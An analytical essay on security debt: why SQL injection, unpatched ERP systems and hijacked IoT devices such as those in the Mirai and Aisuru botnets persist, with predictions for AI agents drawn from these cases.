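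In OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications, injection fell from third place to fifth. OWASP describes SQL injection as low in frequency but high in impact, and XSS as high in frequency but low in impact. One likely reason for the drop is that programmers now seldom write the risky parts themselves. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), written by penetration testers, notes that almost nobody builds an application entirely from scratch, and that ready-made frameworks often handle both data storage and page output.

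Other figures look much worse. A security vendor's data in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New research highlights vulnerability trends still impeding innovation* show at least one case of SQL injection in 35% of educational institutions and 32% of government organisations in 2021. But these figures count organisations, and one organisation may run many sites. If 7% of sites have the flaw, the chance that an organisation with six sites has at least one affected is 1 − 0.93⁶, or about 35%. Both sets of figures can therefore be right. The figure for organisations matters more to an attacker who wants to get into a particular university.

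David C is right about the trend, and "rarely" is a fair word for a typical new website. But it understates the problem for older sites and for organisations that own many of them. It would also be wrong for XSS, which Acunetix still found in one in four of the sites it scanned in 2020.

### Fewer affected sites, more reported flaws

The public catalogue of flaws seems to contradict this. Each entry has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly reported vulnerability. MITRE sorts the entries by type of mistake and ranks the types by how common and severe they are. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, XSS came first and SQL injection second, up from third a year earlier and sixth in the 2019 list, which Security Magazine reproduced.

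Helme, a researcher whose company sells tools against XSS, downloaded the data behind the 2025 ranking and counted the entries for each type of flaw. MITRE also lists how many of those entries are in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. The table adds operating system command injection, in which input becomes part of a command that the computer runs.

| Type of flaw | MITRE rank | CVEs (Helme's count) | Known exploited | Share exploited |
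|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 7,303 | 7 | 0.1% |
| SQL injection | 2 | 3,758 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Operating system command injection | 9 | 748 | 20 | 2.7% |

XSS and SQL injection make up about 28% of the 39,080 entries from June 2024 to June 2025 that MITRE analysed. Part of the rise in their count comes from better labelling, which raises the count for every type even if programmers make no more mistakes. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the publishing organisation named the type of mistake in 67% of entries, up from 53% a year earlier.

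A CVE usually describes a flaw in a product that many people can install. It rarely covers the scripts that a company wrote for its own website, which were the problem at TalkTalk. Each flaw also gets one CVE, whether ten sites use the product or ten million. On a web of 100 million sites, a flaw in a program that 10 million of them run would add one CVE and affect 10% of sites. One flaw in each of 1,000 small add-ons, each used by 100 sites, would add 1,000 CVEs and affect at most 0.1%.

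WordPress, the free publishing software behind a large share of the world's websites, is close to the second case. Thousands of developers write plugins, small add-ons that extend it. The Stack reported that Patchstack, a security company that specialises in these plugins, assigned 7,007 of the 48,185 CVEs published in 2025, more than any other organisation. One researcher told the publication that most XSS entries came from WordPress plugins and older vulnerabilities.

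Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) counts 11,334 new vulnerabilities of all types in WordPress and its add-ons during 2025, 42% more than the year before. Plugins accounted for 91% of them. The WordPress core, which every WordPress site runs, had six, all low priority. The core has many users and experienced maintainers, while a plugin may have one author with no security training, like the PHP beginners of 1999. Developers had not released a fix for 46% of the vulnerabilities before the details became public.

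The small number of exploited flaws in the table doesn't show that plugins are safe, because CISA's catalogue records only the exploitation the agency knows about. The two WordPress flaws attacked most on Patchstack customers' sites in 2025 were XSS flaws in plugins, from 2023 and 2024. None of the top ten was SQL injection. Patchstack sells protection against these attacks and sees only its own customers' sites, but attackers probably wouldn't keep trying two old flaws unless some sites still had them.

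SQL injection also still turns up in expensive commercial products. In 2025, CISA added a flaw in Fortinet's FortiWeb to its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. The flaw let an attacker without a password run SQL commands. FortiWeb is a firewall that companies buy to protect web applications from attacks such as SQL injection.

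## Why do ERP systems stay exposed years after a fix exists?

An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system runs a company's finance, payroll, purchasing and stock from one shared database. When a warehouse worker records a delivery, the system updates the stock, matches the delivery to the purchase order and lets accounts pay the supplier. Anyone who takes control of such a system can read salaries, change suppliers' bank details or stop a factory from shipping goods. Some companies have left known flaws in these systems unfixed for years. The makers are responsible for part of this security debt, but customers create much of it through their own code, the access rights they give staff and delayed updates.

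### A deadline nobody could move

Before ERP, each department often had its own program, and clerks retyped figures from one into another. In 1992 the German company SAP released R/3, which made ERP common in large companies, and Oracle and PeopleSoft sold competing systems. Many older programs stored a year as two digits and would have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies had until 2000 to repair every old program or replace them all with one ERP system, and many chose to replace them.

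These projects worked towards a go-live date, when the company switched to the new system. The American chocolate maker Hershey squeezed a project that its advisers expected to take four years into 30 months. It went live in July 1999 and then could not deliver about $100 million of sweets in time for Halloween. The failure shows what project teams feared, though it had nothing to do with security. Teams with that fear had good reason to give people broad access and plan to restrict it later.

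Companies also write their own programs inside ERP systems, because a standard system rarely matches how they already work. For example, a program might calculate a discount that only one customer gets. These programs often stay in use after the people who wrote them have left, and they can depend on details of the original software that the vendor later needs to change.

### How access rights pile up

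Accountants have long relied on segregation of duties, the rule that no single person should be able to carry out every step of a transaction. For example, one clerk adds suppliers and another approves payments, because a clerk who could do both could invent a supplier and pay themselves. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, so auditors look for such combinations of permissions in ERP systems.

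Suppose Maria works in purchasing and can add suppliers. She moves to accounts to approve payments but keeps her old right for a few weeks to help her replacement, and then nobody remembers to remove it. A new colleague gets a copy of Maria's account because that is quicker than working out what he needs. Consultants often received almost unlimited rights before go-live because one missing right could hold up a day of testing. SAP supplies a profile, SAP_ALL, that grants nearly everything.

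Cleaning up access rights is tedious because the danger comes from combinations. Someone with 10 rights has 45 pairs of rights, and someone with 40 has 780. Most pairs are harmless, but somebody has to know which are not. A manager who removes the wrong right may stop the payroll, but will probably never hear about a dangerous one left in place. If a company connects an AI agent through Maria's account, the agent gets all her rights.

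A technical flaw can make segregation of duties irrelevant. Onapsis, which sells security products for ERP systems, explains in *Active Cyberattacks on Business-Critical SAP Applications* that an attacker who gets into an unpatched SAP system without a password could create a new user with maximum rights. Segregation of duties also fails if an attacker guesses the password of an account that already has too many rights, and Onapsis saw attackers trying this as well.

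### From a published fix to an installed one

After a vendor publishes a fix, several people at the customer have to act, and each has a reason to wait.

| Step | Who decides | Cost of acting quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the fix applies | System administrators | Time spent on fixes the company may not need |
| Test it against custom programs | Developers and department staff | Days away from their own work |
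| Shut the system down | Heads of finance, sales and production | Late orders, invoices or accounts |
| Install it and check the result | System administrators | Blame if something breaks |

The first step alone can be a lot of work. SAP published 42 new and updated advisories in November 2026, nine of them for critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *SAP Patches Critical ICM2SHELL, ProxyGate Vulnerabilities*).

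Suppose a company allows its ERP system to go offline once a quarter, and testing a fix takes 30 days. If the fix comes out on a random day, the company will wait an average of 45 more days after testing for the next shutdown, so it is exposed for about 75 days. If testing ends just after a shutdown, the total is about 120 days.

The company could shut the system down early instead. If that costs $300,000 and a breach would cost the company $20 million, waiting is cheaper as long as the chance of a breach in the meantime is below:

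$300,000 ÷ $20,000,000 = 1.5%

If the breach would also cost employees and customers $40 million, the break-even chance for everyone together is 0.5%. At a 1% chance, the company saves money by waiting, but the people whose data it holds would be better off with the shutdown. Most delays also end without an attack, so managers come to believe waiting is safe.

Each postponed update makes the next one harder. Oracle's October 2025 emergency patch for its E-Business Suite worked only on systems with the October 2023 update, so customers two years behind had to catch up during an attack. Vendors also stop supporting old versions. When attackers exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver platform in 2025, customers on version 7.40 or older got no patch and had to upgrade or use a workaround, according to Onapsis' *Active Exploitation of SAP Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2025-31324, SAP Security Note 3594142)*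 (2025).

### Flaws left open for years

The best-known case of long delay involves the Invoker Servlet, a function built into the Java version of NetWeaver, the platform on which many SAP products run. It let people run code on the server without logging in, and SAP released a fix in 2010. In May 2016, the US government's computer emergency team (US-CERT) warned in *TA16-132A* that the flaw affected at least 36 organisations worldwide and could give an attacker complete control of their business data. According to Vulners' *CVE-2010-5326*, attackers exploited it from 2013 to 2016. Inside SAP reports that 13 of the affected organisations each had more than $10 billion in annual revenue, so a shortage of technical staff is unlikely to explain their delay.

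Customisation was part of the reason. CyberCureME's *Attackers exploit a weakness that SAP patched six years ago*, citing Reuters, explains that the patch broke custom software written for the unpatched version. A company whose programs relied on the unsafe function had to rewrite them before installing SAP's free fix.

Some ERP systems are exposed by unsafe settings rather than programming errors. In April 2019, researchers at a conference presented attack tools, known as 10KBLAZE, for SAP systems with such settings. According to CISA's *New Exploits for Unsecure SAP Systems*, SAP's Message Server, which passes requests between parts of the system, did not check who was connecting by default, and the default settings of the SAP Gateway let any computer on the internal network run operating system commands anonymously. The researchers had found about 900 vulnerable gateways and 693 exposed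 Message Servers on the internet in the United States. They also counted 1,181 exposed SAP routers, but CISA could not tell whether these were vulnerable.

Onapsis' *New Critical Public Exploits Put SAP Applications at Risk* reports that SAP had published instructions for closing these gaps more than ten years earlier, and estimates that about 900,000 systems were misconfigured. That would be more than two for each of the 400,000 organisations that SecurityWeek says use SAP, which is possible because companies usually run separate copies for development, testing and daily business. But the estimate comes from a company that sells protection, and most of these systems would be inside company networks. To close the gaps, a customer has to list every computer that should be able to connect, and leaving one out can cut off a warehouse or a bank link.

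A modest severity score can delay the installation of a fix. SAP fixed a flaw in its NetWeaver portal on 11 November 2025 and rated it medium, at 6.5 out of 10. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 20 November 2026 (Intruder, *CVE-2025-42884*, 2025) and gave federal agencies three days to act. Three days later, *SAP NetWeaver, Cisco Expressway Flaws Exploited in Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were using a NetWeaver flaw to obtain information. A company that always fixed the most severe flaws first could easily have left this one unpatched for a year.

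### Attacks within days of a fix

Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the software before and after. On 13 July 2020, SAP fixed CVE-2020-6287, a missing login check in a configuration wizard that was present by default in many products. CISA's *Critical Vulnerability in SAP NetWeaver AS Java* warned the same day that attackers could reverse-engineer the patch. It advised customers who could not patch to disable the wizard, and to monitor the system closely if that would take more than 24 hours. Onapsis recorded mass scanning for vulnerable systems within three days, public exploit code after four and code that created an administrator account after nine, when the company with quarterly shutdowns would still have been testing the patch.

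SAP and Onapsis published a broader study in April 2021, which counted more than 300 successful exploitations of SAP systems since mid-2020. Attackers exploited some flaws less than 72 hours after SAP released the patch. In some cases they installed the patch themselves after breaking in, which hid the break-in and kept rivals out. The Record's *SAP systems usually come under attack 72 hours after a patch* made the fastest cases sound typical. It also reports that the systems were decoys connected to the internet, so the results cannot show how often attackers reach an ordinary company's system. Onapsis keeps its exact methods confidential, and both companies said they knew of no customer breaches tied to the research, as Vumetric's *SAP and Onapsis detail findings of potential exploits on unprotected SAP apps* (2021) notes.

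A more recent case supports the short timescale. In October 2026, Oracle patched an SQL injection flaw in E-Business Suite that let attackers run code on the server without logging in (Arghire, 2026, *Hackers Start Probing Fresh Oracle EBS Vulnerability*). Attackers were probing for it about a week later, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Probe Critical Oracle EBS Flaw a Week After Patch* (2026).

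### Attacks before a fix existed

Patching quickly does not help against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has released a fix. The 2025 NetWeaver zero-day, CVE-2025-31324, let anyone upload files without logging in. It was in Visual Composer, a tool that let business analysts build applications without writing code. Visual Composer was optional, but Onapsis found it on at least half of SAP's Java systems and perhaps as many as 70%.

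Attacks began in mid-March 2025, and SAP learned of the flaw in early April, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SAP released an emergency patch on 24 April, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that companies were reluctant to take such important systems offline to install it. On 28 April, the security firm Nextron said attackers had planted remote-control programs on more than 1,100 systems, mostly at large companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Stack. The patch fixed the flaw but did not remove these programs. In May, SAP fixed a second flaw that Onapsis had found by reconstructing the attacks, as Tenable's *CVE-2025-31324* explains.

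Oracle's customers had even less warning. In *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign*, Google researchers Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues (2025) found that attackers had been breaking into E-Business Suite since at least 9 August 2025, probably through CVE-2025-61882. Executives began receiving extortion emails on 29 September. Oracle first suggested that the attackers had used flaws it had patched in July, then released an emergency patch on 4 October, eight weeks after the first confirmed attacks. Google's chief analyst told The Hacker News (2025) that dozens of organisations were probably affected.

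In 2026, an extortion group called ShinyHunters did much the same to PeopleSoft, now an Oracle product. *ShinyHunters Targets Education Sector with Oracle PeopleSoft Exploit* (2026), by Google's security firm Mandiant, dates the first attacks to between 27 May and 9 June. Mandiant notified more than 100 organisations, 68% of them universities and colleges, according to Security Affairs' *Oracle PeopleSoft RCE Flaw Used as Zero-Day in Ongoing ShinyHunters Campaign*.

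Accounts differ on when a patch became available. Oracle's alert of 10 June recommended mitigations, which make an attack harder without removing the flaw. *ShinyHunters breached 100+ companies through an unpatched Oracle PeopleSoft zero-day* (Constantin, 2026) reported a day later that no patch existed, while *ShinyHunters exploiting workarounds for Oracle PeopleSoft bug, Mandiant warns* (Greig, 2026) dates the patch to 10 June. A patch certainly existed by September, when ShinyHunters bypassed the published workarounds and attacked organisations that had used them without patching. Mandiant found the attackers' programs on dozens of systems in universities, hospitals, government bodies and other organisations. ShinyHunters also claimed to have broken into the FBI through PeopleSoft. The FBI acknowledged a breach and told staff to assume that the attackers were taking the personal information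 of all its employees.

### Market pressure or the cost of downtime?

| Flaw | First known attacks, relative to the fix | Known scale |
|---|---|---|
| Invoker Servlet | About 3 years after | At least 36 organisations |
| CVE-2020-6287 (SAP) | Scanning within 3 days | No count |
| CVE-2025-31324 (SAP) | About 6 weeks before | More than 1,100 systems |
| CVE-2025-61882 (Oracle) | 8 weeks before | Dozens of organisations |
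| CVE-2026-35273 (PeopleSoft) | 2 weeks before Oracle's alert | More than 100 organisations notified |
| CVE-2025-42884 (SAP) | Listed as exploited a year after | No count |

Slow customers cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest counts come from attacks that began before a fix existed, on flaws in the product as sold. Advisories describe these mistakes but rarely explain how they happened, so it is hard to tell whether haste caused them. The unsafe defaults fit the market explanation better. The gateway existed to connect SAP to other companies' software, and a maker that wants to be at the centre of its customers' operations has reason to make connecting easy, just as Microsoft had reason to leave Windows open to developers.

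Customers cause most of the long delay after a fix is released. Replacing an ERP system can take years, an extreme form of lock-in, so customers who dislike the maintenance can't easily leave or avoid the shutdowns it requires. Some of the delay would probably remain even if patching were free and caused no downtime, since the firms that Murciano-Goroff and colleagues studied were slow to install even free web server updates, which are far less disruptive than an ERP shutdown. The share due to each cause is hard to estimate, but market pressure seems to explain more of how the debt arose, and downtime and custom code more of why it lasted.

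### Have cloud versions and safer defaults shortened the delay?

A company that moves its ERP system to the cloud by running the same software on rented servers still has to install every patch. SAP and Onapsis found that attackers discovered and broke into some new, unprotected SAP systems on rented servers in under three hours. If the company instead subscribes to a version that the vendor runs, the vendor tests and installs each fix for everyone and limits what customers may change. This removes most of the steps at which somebody could choose to delay a fix.

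Having the vendor run the system should shorten the delay considerably, but direct evidence is thin. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues found that firms with cloud-hosted websites updated more quickly, though careful firms may also be more likely to choose the cloud. According to UT Austin's *ShinyHunters targets Oracle PeopleSoft at 100-plus universities and colleges*, ShinyHunters claimed to have breached both cloud-hosted and on-premises PeopleSoft systems. Even if true, this is not evidence against vendor-run systems in particular, because a customer or contractor may have been running the cloud-hosted software. Vendors also cannot patch the systems they run against flaws they have not yet found.

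Since 2019, SAP has switched on stricter settings in new installations of S/4HANA, its current ERP product, but owners of older systems generally have to make such changes themselves and risk cutting off something they need. Safer settings also do little about errors in code that every system shares. In September 2026, SAP patched a flaw of maximum severity in its kernel, the core program under its applications. Muncaster (2026) reports in *SAP Patches Maximum Severity “Overpass” Flaw* that the flaw exists by default in a range of components and that attackers could reach it through the connection every user's screen relies on. More than 10,000 systems on the internet might have been vulnerable, and each owner still had to find time to install the patch.

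## Why are connected devices still being hijacked ten years after Mirai?

A company that runs an ERP system has administrators who can install a patch, even if they take months, but a camera or TV box in someone's home usually has no administrator. Everyday products with an internet connection, known as the Internet of Things (IoT), are small computers that can send traffic to any address online. In 2016, the Mirai botnet hijacked hundreds of thousands of them. One of its creators published the source code that autumn, and attackers still reuse it. The largest botnets now have several times as many devices as Mirai did.

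### How companies make a cheap camera

The company whose name is on a camera may have written little of the camera's software. According to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a report by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, chip makers commonly supply each chip with a software development kit containing the drivers, libraries and settings that make the chip work. Manufacturers add their own software and brand to the kit. The result, called firmware, goes into the device at the factory.

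A flaw in the kit can therefore reach many brands, and often no company takes responsibility for it. The chip maker has already sold its chips, and the manufacturer may not know what the kit contains or may assume that the chip maker has secured it. The problem can last for years. Development of Boa, a small program that can serve a device's settings page, ended in 2005, but Censys found more than 500,000 systems running it in July 2026, including over 82,000 with a Wi-Fi camera. About 19,900 also had a certificate from the chip maker Realtek, which fits Microsoft's 2022 finding that Boa often enters products through chip makers' kits.

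Owners can't remove Boa themselves. Consumer firmware usually comes as a single file digitally signed by the maker, so replacing one part requires a new release from the maker. Makers stop issuing releases when they end support for a product.

An invented example shows why a seller might not fix a flaw. A brand sells 50,000 cameras at a profit of $2 each, or $100,000 in total. Adapting, testing and distributing one fix would cost $40,000, or 40% of that profit, and would sell no extra cameras because buyers cannot see the difference. If 20 such brands use the same kit and each pays for its own fix, removing the flaw from all 1 million cameras costs $800,000, or 80 cents each. A software firm of the kind Arora and colleagues modelled would write one fix for all of them, at 4 cents each.

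Camera brands also lack the incentive that Anderson and Moore saw for dominant software makers to strengthen security later. A buyer can replace a cheap camera with another brand's in an afternoon, so a camera maker gains less from its existing customers and has less reason to look after them.

### How Mirai spread

Mirai's creators ran a company that sold protection to operators of Minecraft game servers, and they used the botnet to attack the servers they offered to protect. The botnet mainly launched distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many computers flood a target with more traffic than it can handle.

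Antonakakis, April and colleagues give the most detailed account of the botnet in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. They monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for seven months and recorded 116.2 billion probes carrying a mark unique to Mirai's code. They matched the source addresses with Censys scans to identify the devices, set up decoys to collect the malware, and obtained records from companies that had faced its attacks. Because home internet addresses change often, they estimated the botnet's size from the number of devices scanning at the start of each hour.

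Mirai at first spread by guessing passwords, without needing a programming error. An infected device contacted random internet addresses until it found another device that accepted remote logins, then tried 10 username and password pairs from a list of 62. Many were factory settings that owners had never changed. The published code had 46 different passwords, and the variants that researchers collected had 371 between them.

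If Mirai was equally likely to try each username and password pair on its list, a device whose login was on the list had roughly a one in six chance of infection at each visit. After ten visits, the chance was about 80%. Each infected device also began searching for others, so visits became more frequent as the botnet grew. Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. Restarting a device removed the malware but left the password unchanged, so the device could be infected again.

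The Mirai botnet held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016. It peaked at about 600,000 in late November, after one variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

Cameras, video recorders and home routers made up most of the infected devices that Antonakakis and colleagues could identify. They concluded that the market shares and design decisions of a handful of manufacturers strongly influenced which devices joined the botnet. The leading manufacturers were Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik, but the ranking is uncertain because the researchers could identify only 31.5% of the device responses they examined. Their password list still supports the broader conclusion. Six of the 46 passwords belonged to cameras they labelled HiSilicon, and one to Realtek routers. Both companies make chips, so some factory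 logins may have come from the chipmaker and appeared under several brands.

On 21 September 2016, Mirai flooded security journalist Brian Krebs's blog with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. In October, an attack that peaked at an estimated 1 terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think that the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services, including PlayStation's, and disrupted the other websites incidentally. At the time of the attack on Krebs, the infected devices were disproportionately in South America and Southeast Asia, but half of Mirai's targets over the following months were in the United States.

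### From factory passwords to open debugging access

Aisuru, a botnet that researchers first identified in 2024, descends from Mirai but relies heavily on new firmware flaws. *Aisuru botnet* (2025), from the DDoS-protection company Cloudflare, estimated that Aisuru had doubled in four weeks to about 500,000 systems, including Linksys and Totolink routers and Zyxel firewalls.

Kimwolf, an Android version of Aisuru, appeared in October 2025. By January 2026 it had infected more than two million devices, mainly through unofficial Android TV boxes, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Its operators looked for boxes with an open Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets developers install programs on a device and control it. If the seller leaves the tool open without a login check, anyone who can connect to the box can take it over, and the owner can't prevent this by changing a password.

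A home router normally blocks connections from outside, which should protect even a badly configured device. Kimwolf got around this through residential proxies, services that route their customers' traffic through devices in ordinary homes. If one device in a home is part of such a service, an attacker may be able to use it to reach the others. For example, a phone running an app with a hidden proxy could expose a TV box on the same network.

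Some devices arrive already infected. In June 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were infecting TV boxes and other products before purchase or during setup. Cloudflare also mentions an alleged compromise of a firmware supply chain among the ways Aisuru spread. Deliberately installed malware is not strictly security debt, because nobody put off a repair, but a brand that never examines its suppliers' software is likely to miss malware as well as old flaws.

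Attackers also still hijack devices by guessing passwords, which Censys says is the method most of Mirai's descendants rely on. Censys counted 117,000 login pages for home fibre routers that were visible from the internet. It infers that many of these routers still have factory settings, although a visible login page does not prove that the password is unchanged. Britain has banned shared factory passwords on new products, but the ban does little about debugging access that needs no password.

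| | Mirai, 2016 | Aisuru and Kimwolf, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Main way in | Factory passwords | Firmware flaws and open debugging access |
| Main devices | Routers, cameras, video recorders | Android TV boxes, routers, cameras |
| Size | 200,000–300,000, peaking at 600,000 | Estimated 1–4 million |
| Largest attack | About 1 terabit per second | 31.4 terabits per second |

The Hacker News (2026) dates the largest attack to November 2025. This fits Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*, which puts it a few weeks before a separate campaign against Cloudflare and its customers. That campaign began on 19 December 2025 and peaked at 24 terabits per second. TechRadar's *The biggest DDoS attack ever has been detected* mistakenly gives 19 December as the date of the largest attack.

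The attack lasted 35 seconds. If 1 million devices took part, each sent about 31 megabits per second, roughly the traffic of a few high-definition video streams. A family watching television might have seen the picture freeze briefly and blamed the internet connection.

### What happened after the March 2026 takedown

On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized internet domains and servers that controlled the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, while Canada and Germany acted against the people running them. Together the four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The operators had sold access to other criminals, and court documents allege that the botnets issued more than 300,000 attack commands. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old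 man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

Seizing control servers cuts devices off from their operators but does not repair the devices, so other criminals can take them over. Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's reported control servers survived the takedown, but within four months the reported total was more than double what it had been before. Members of the public submit these reports, so part of the increase may come from people looking harder.

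Censys reports that the telecoms company Nokia, which took part in the operation, found that Kimwolf had broken up into more than 20 competing botnets. Nokia also found that the number of devices active in DDoS attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. That is far more than the four botnets had together, so the count probably includes devices in many other botnets.

The evidence from very large attacks is more mixed. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 935 attacks above 1 terabit per second in the first half of the year, with 130 in the first quarter, when the takedown happened, and 805 in the second. This surge does not show that the botnets had recovered, because Cloudflare also saw attackers shifting towards reflection, in which they trick ordinary servers into sending large replies to the victim. In the third quarter the count fell to 251, and Cloudflare (2026) suggested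 that the police action might explain the fall. But that was still nearly twice the first-quarter count, and attacks of all sizes on networks were about three times as common as a year earlier.

New botnets also keep appearing. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Evooo1Bot, which became active in July 2026, reuses Mirai's attack code and turns devices into lasting proxies. The security company Fortinet lists ten known flaws that the botnet tries to exploit in *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026). The oldest has a CVE number from 2007 and affects an office telephone system, while others affect home routers from Netgear, Tenda and D-Link.

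### Why nobody repairs the devices

Most owners have no reason to suspect anything, because an infected camera still shows a picture. Criminals also have more and more reason to stay unnoticed. In October 2025, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Aisuru's operators had begun renting out hundreds of thousands of devices as proxies, which is quieter and more lucrative than flooding websites with traffic. Some of the demand came from companies collecting data for AI projects.

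Even a responsible maker would struggle to warn its customers. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that IoT devices carry no public sign of who owns them and that makers have no established way to reach buyers. They suggest requiring each device to register an email address. Censys partly blames owners who keep the factory settings. Teaching people to change passwords would help with some routers, but not with TV boxes that need new firmware nobody is going to write.

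Devices can outlast the companies that sold them. Suppose a brand sells 1 million cameras with a serious flaw and then closes, and owners throw away 15% of the remaining cameras each year. About 444,000 are still in use after five years and about 197,000 after ten, which is close to the size of Mirai in its steady phase. Nobody is left to issue patches for them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to make sellers provide updates, but it cannot make a company that no longer exists do so.

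The people harmed are mostly strangers to both the device's owner and its seller. Some victims told US investigators they had lost tens of thousands of dollars. Akamai, an internet company that helped with the takedown, says these attacks can also seriously degrade service for internet providers and their customers. A camera's seller therefore has even less reason to act than a software maker whose own customers bear some of the harm.

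Repairs have gone much faster where one company had the means and a reason to act. In November 2016, a Mirai variant took more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany offline by attacking their routers. The company had a strong reason to hurry because its own customers had lost service. It could update the routers automatically, and it patched them soon afterwards with little effort from their owners. But the update system also needed protection, since Antonakakis and colleagues trace the botnet's spread to a flaw in it.

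Internet providers may have helped elsewhere. Between September 2016 and February 2017, Mirai infections fell by 98.5% on Telefónica's network in Colombia, by 90% on Vietnam's VNPT and by 80% on Claro. These three networks accounted for about 30% of the total decline, which suggests that some providers intervened. This fits Varian's view that network operators are well placed to deal with insecure computers. A provider can block attack traffic or disconnect a customer, but it cannot write new firmware for a TV box bought from another company.

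## What do the three histories predict for a new kind of software?

The table below compares the three histories, which differ most in who could make a repair.

| | Early web applications | ERP systems | Connected devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created the debt | Website developers, often copying unsafe examples | Vendors, through flaws and unsafe defaults; customers, through custom code and excess access rights | Chip makers, manufacturers and brands |
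| Who could fix it | Each site's owner, one query at a time | The vendor wrote the patch, and each customer had to install it | The maker, if it still existed |
| Who paid | Mostly the people whose data attackers took | Customer companies and the people in their records | Mostly the targets of attacks, and internet providers |
| How long it lasted | Over 20 years for SQL injection as a type of flaw | Six years for one well-known flaw, over ten for some unsafe settings | Often until someone discards the device |
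| What reduced it | Frameworks and browsers with safe defaults | Stricter settings in new installations and, probably, systems run by the vendor | One telecoms company's automatic updates, and probably action by some internet providers |

### Six predictions

If these patterns come from the way companies sell software, rather than from something specific to websites, accounts or cameras, they should appear in AI agents too. Each prediction below comes with an observation that would count against it.

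1. Known types of flaw will return in new code. Protection against SQL injection came to sit in frameworks, so developers who move to new tools can leave it behind without noticing. CISA's *Eliminating SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Software*, issued with the FBI after an attack that affected thousands of organisations, complains that manufacturers still ship the flaw after two decades of warnings. In MITRE's 2025 ranking, missing authorisation, where a program never checks whether a user may do what they ask, rose from ninth place to fourth. A reader who signed a mailing-list post as Joe counted five types of flaw that have been on the list since 2009. Any large program will contain a few old mistakes, so the test has to be a rate. The prediction fails if reviewers find these flaws no more often in young agent products than in established software of similar size.

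2. Exposure will follow the default setting. Researchers whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Worldwide Browser Patch Rates* measured how many people had the newest version of their browser in 2007. The share never exceeded 80% for Firefox or 46% for Opera on any day, and the researchers put this down mainly to the design and default settings of automatic updates. With agents, the settings to watch are which files an agent can reach and whether it asks before acting. It would count against the prediction if most users of a permissive product tightened its settings within a few weeks.

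3. Adoption will outrun review and patching. Suppose a company uses 100 agents and has reviewed 50 of them. A year later it uses 300 and has doubled its reviews to 100. Its security team has worked hard, but the reviewed share has dropped from a half to a third, and the number of unreviewed agents has risen from 50 to 200. A reviewed share that held steady while use grew quickly would be evidence against this, as would users installing most patches within days.

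4. The people who decide to ship will bear little of the loss. One large payout, like Equifax's, would not refute this. Agent makers would have to accept liability routinely, and to strangers as well as customers. This will be hard to check because victims seldom publish what an attack cost them.

5. Debt will fall when a platform owner changes a default or a law changes who pays, and advice to users will do little. The evidence for defaults is much better than the evidence for laws. In none of the three histories did a law clearly reduce the debt, so that half of the prediction rests mainly on Anderson's comparison of cash machine fraud. Advice may also work indirectly, because the people who built safer frameworks had presumably read the warnings. A lasting fall in some type of flaw after a publicity campaign, with no change in defaults or liability, would count against the prediction.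 So would a safer default that most users switched off.

6. Abandoned installations will stay exposed for years. Agents could turn out differently here. Many depend on a model that runs on its maker's servers, so they stop when the subscription lapses or the maker withdraws the model, whereas a camera keeps working after its maker has closed. But an agent that uses a model on its owner's computer would carry on, and a dead agent's passwords and access keys may remain valid. The prediction fails if a count in a few years' time finds that nearly all unmaintained agents have stopped and lost their access. Companies put agents into wide use only in 2025, so it is too early for that count.

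### What three bad cases can prove

All three histories concern products that went wrong, which limits what we can infer from them. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) explains why. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing economies, such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, whose governments all controlled or repressed trade unions, and concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among a handful of East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across a much larger group of developing countries, it accounted for 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed unions just as often, but the earlier studies had left them out.

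The same mistake is easy to make about haste. Suppose that 80% of commercial software ships in a hurry and that haste has no effect on security. If someone picked three badly insecure products at random, the chance that all three were rushed would be:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

So finding commercial pressure behind all three histories proves little without a look at rushed products that turned out well.

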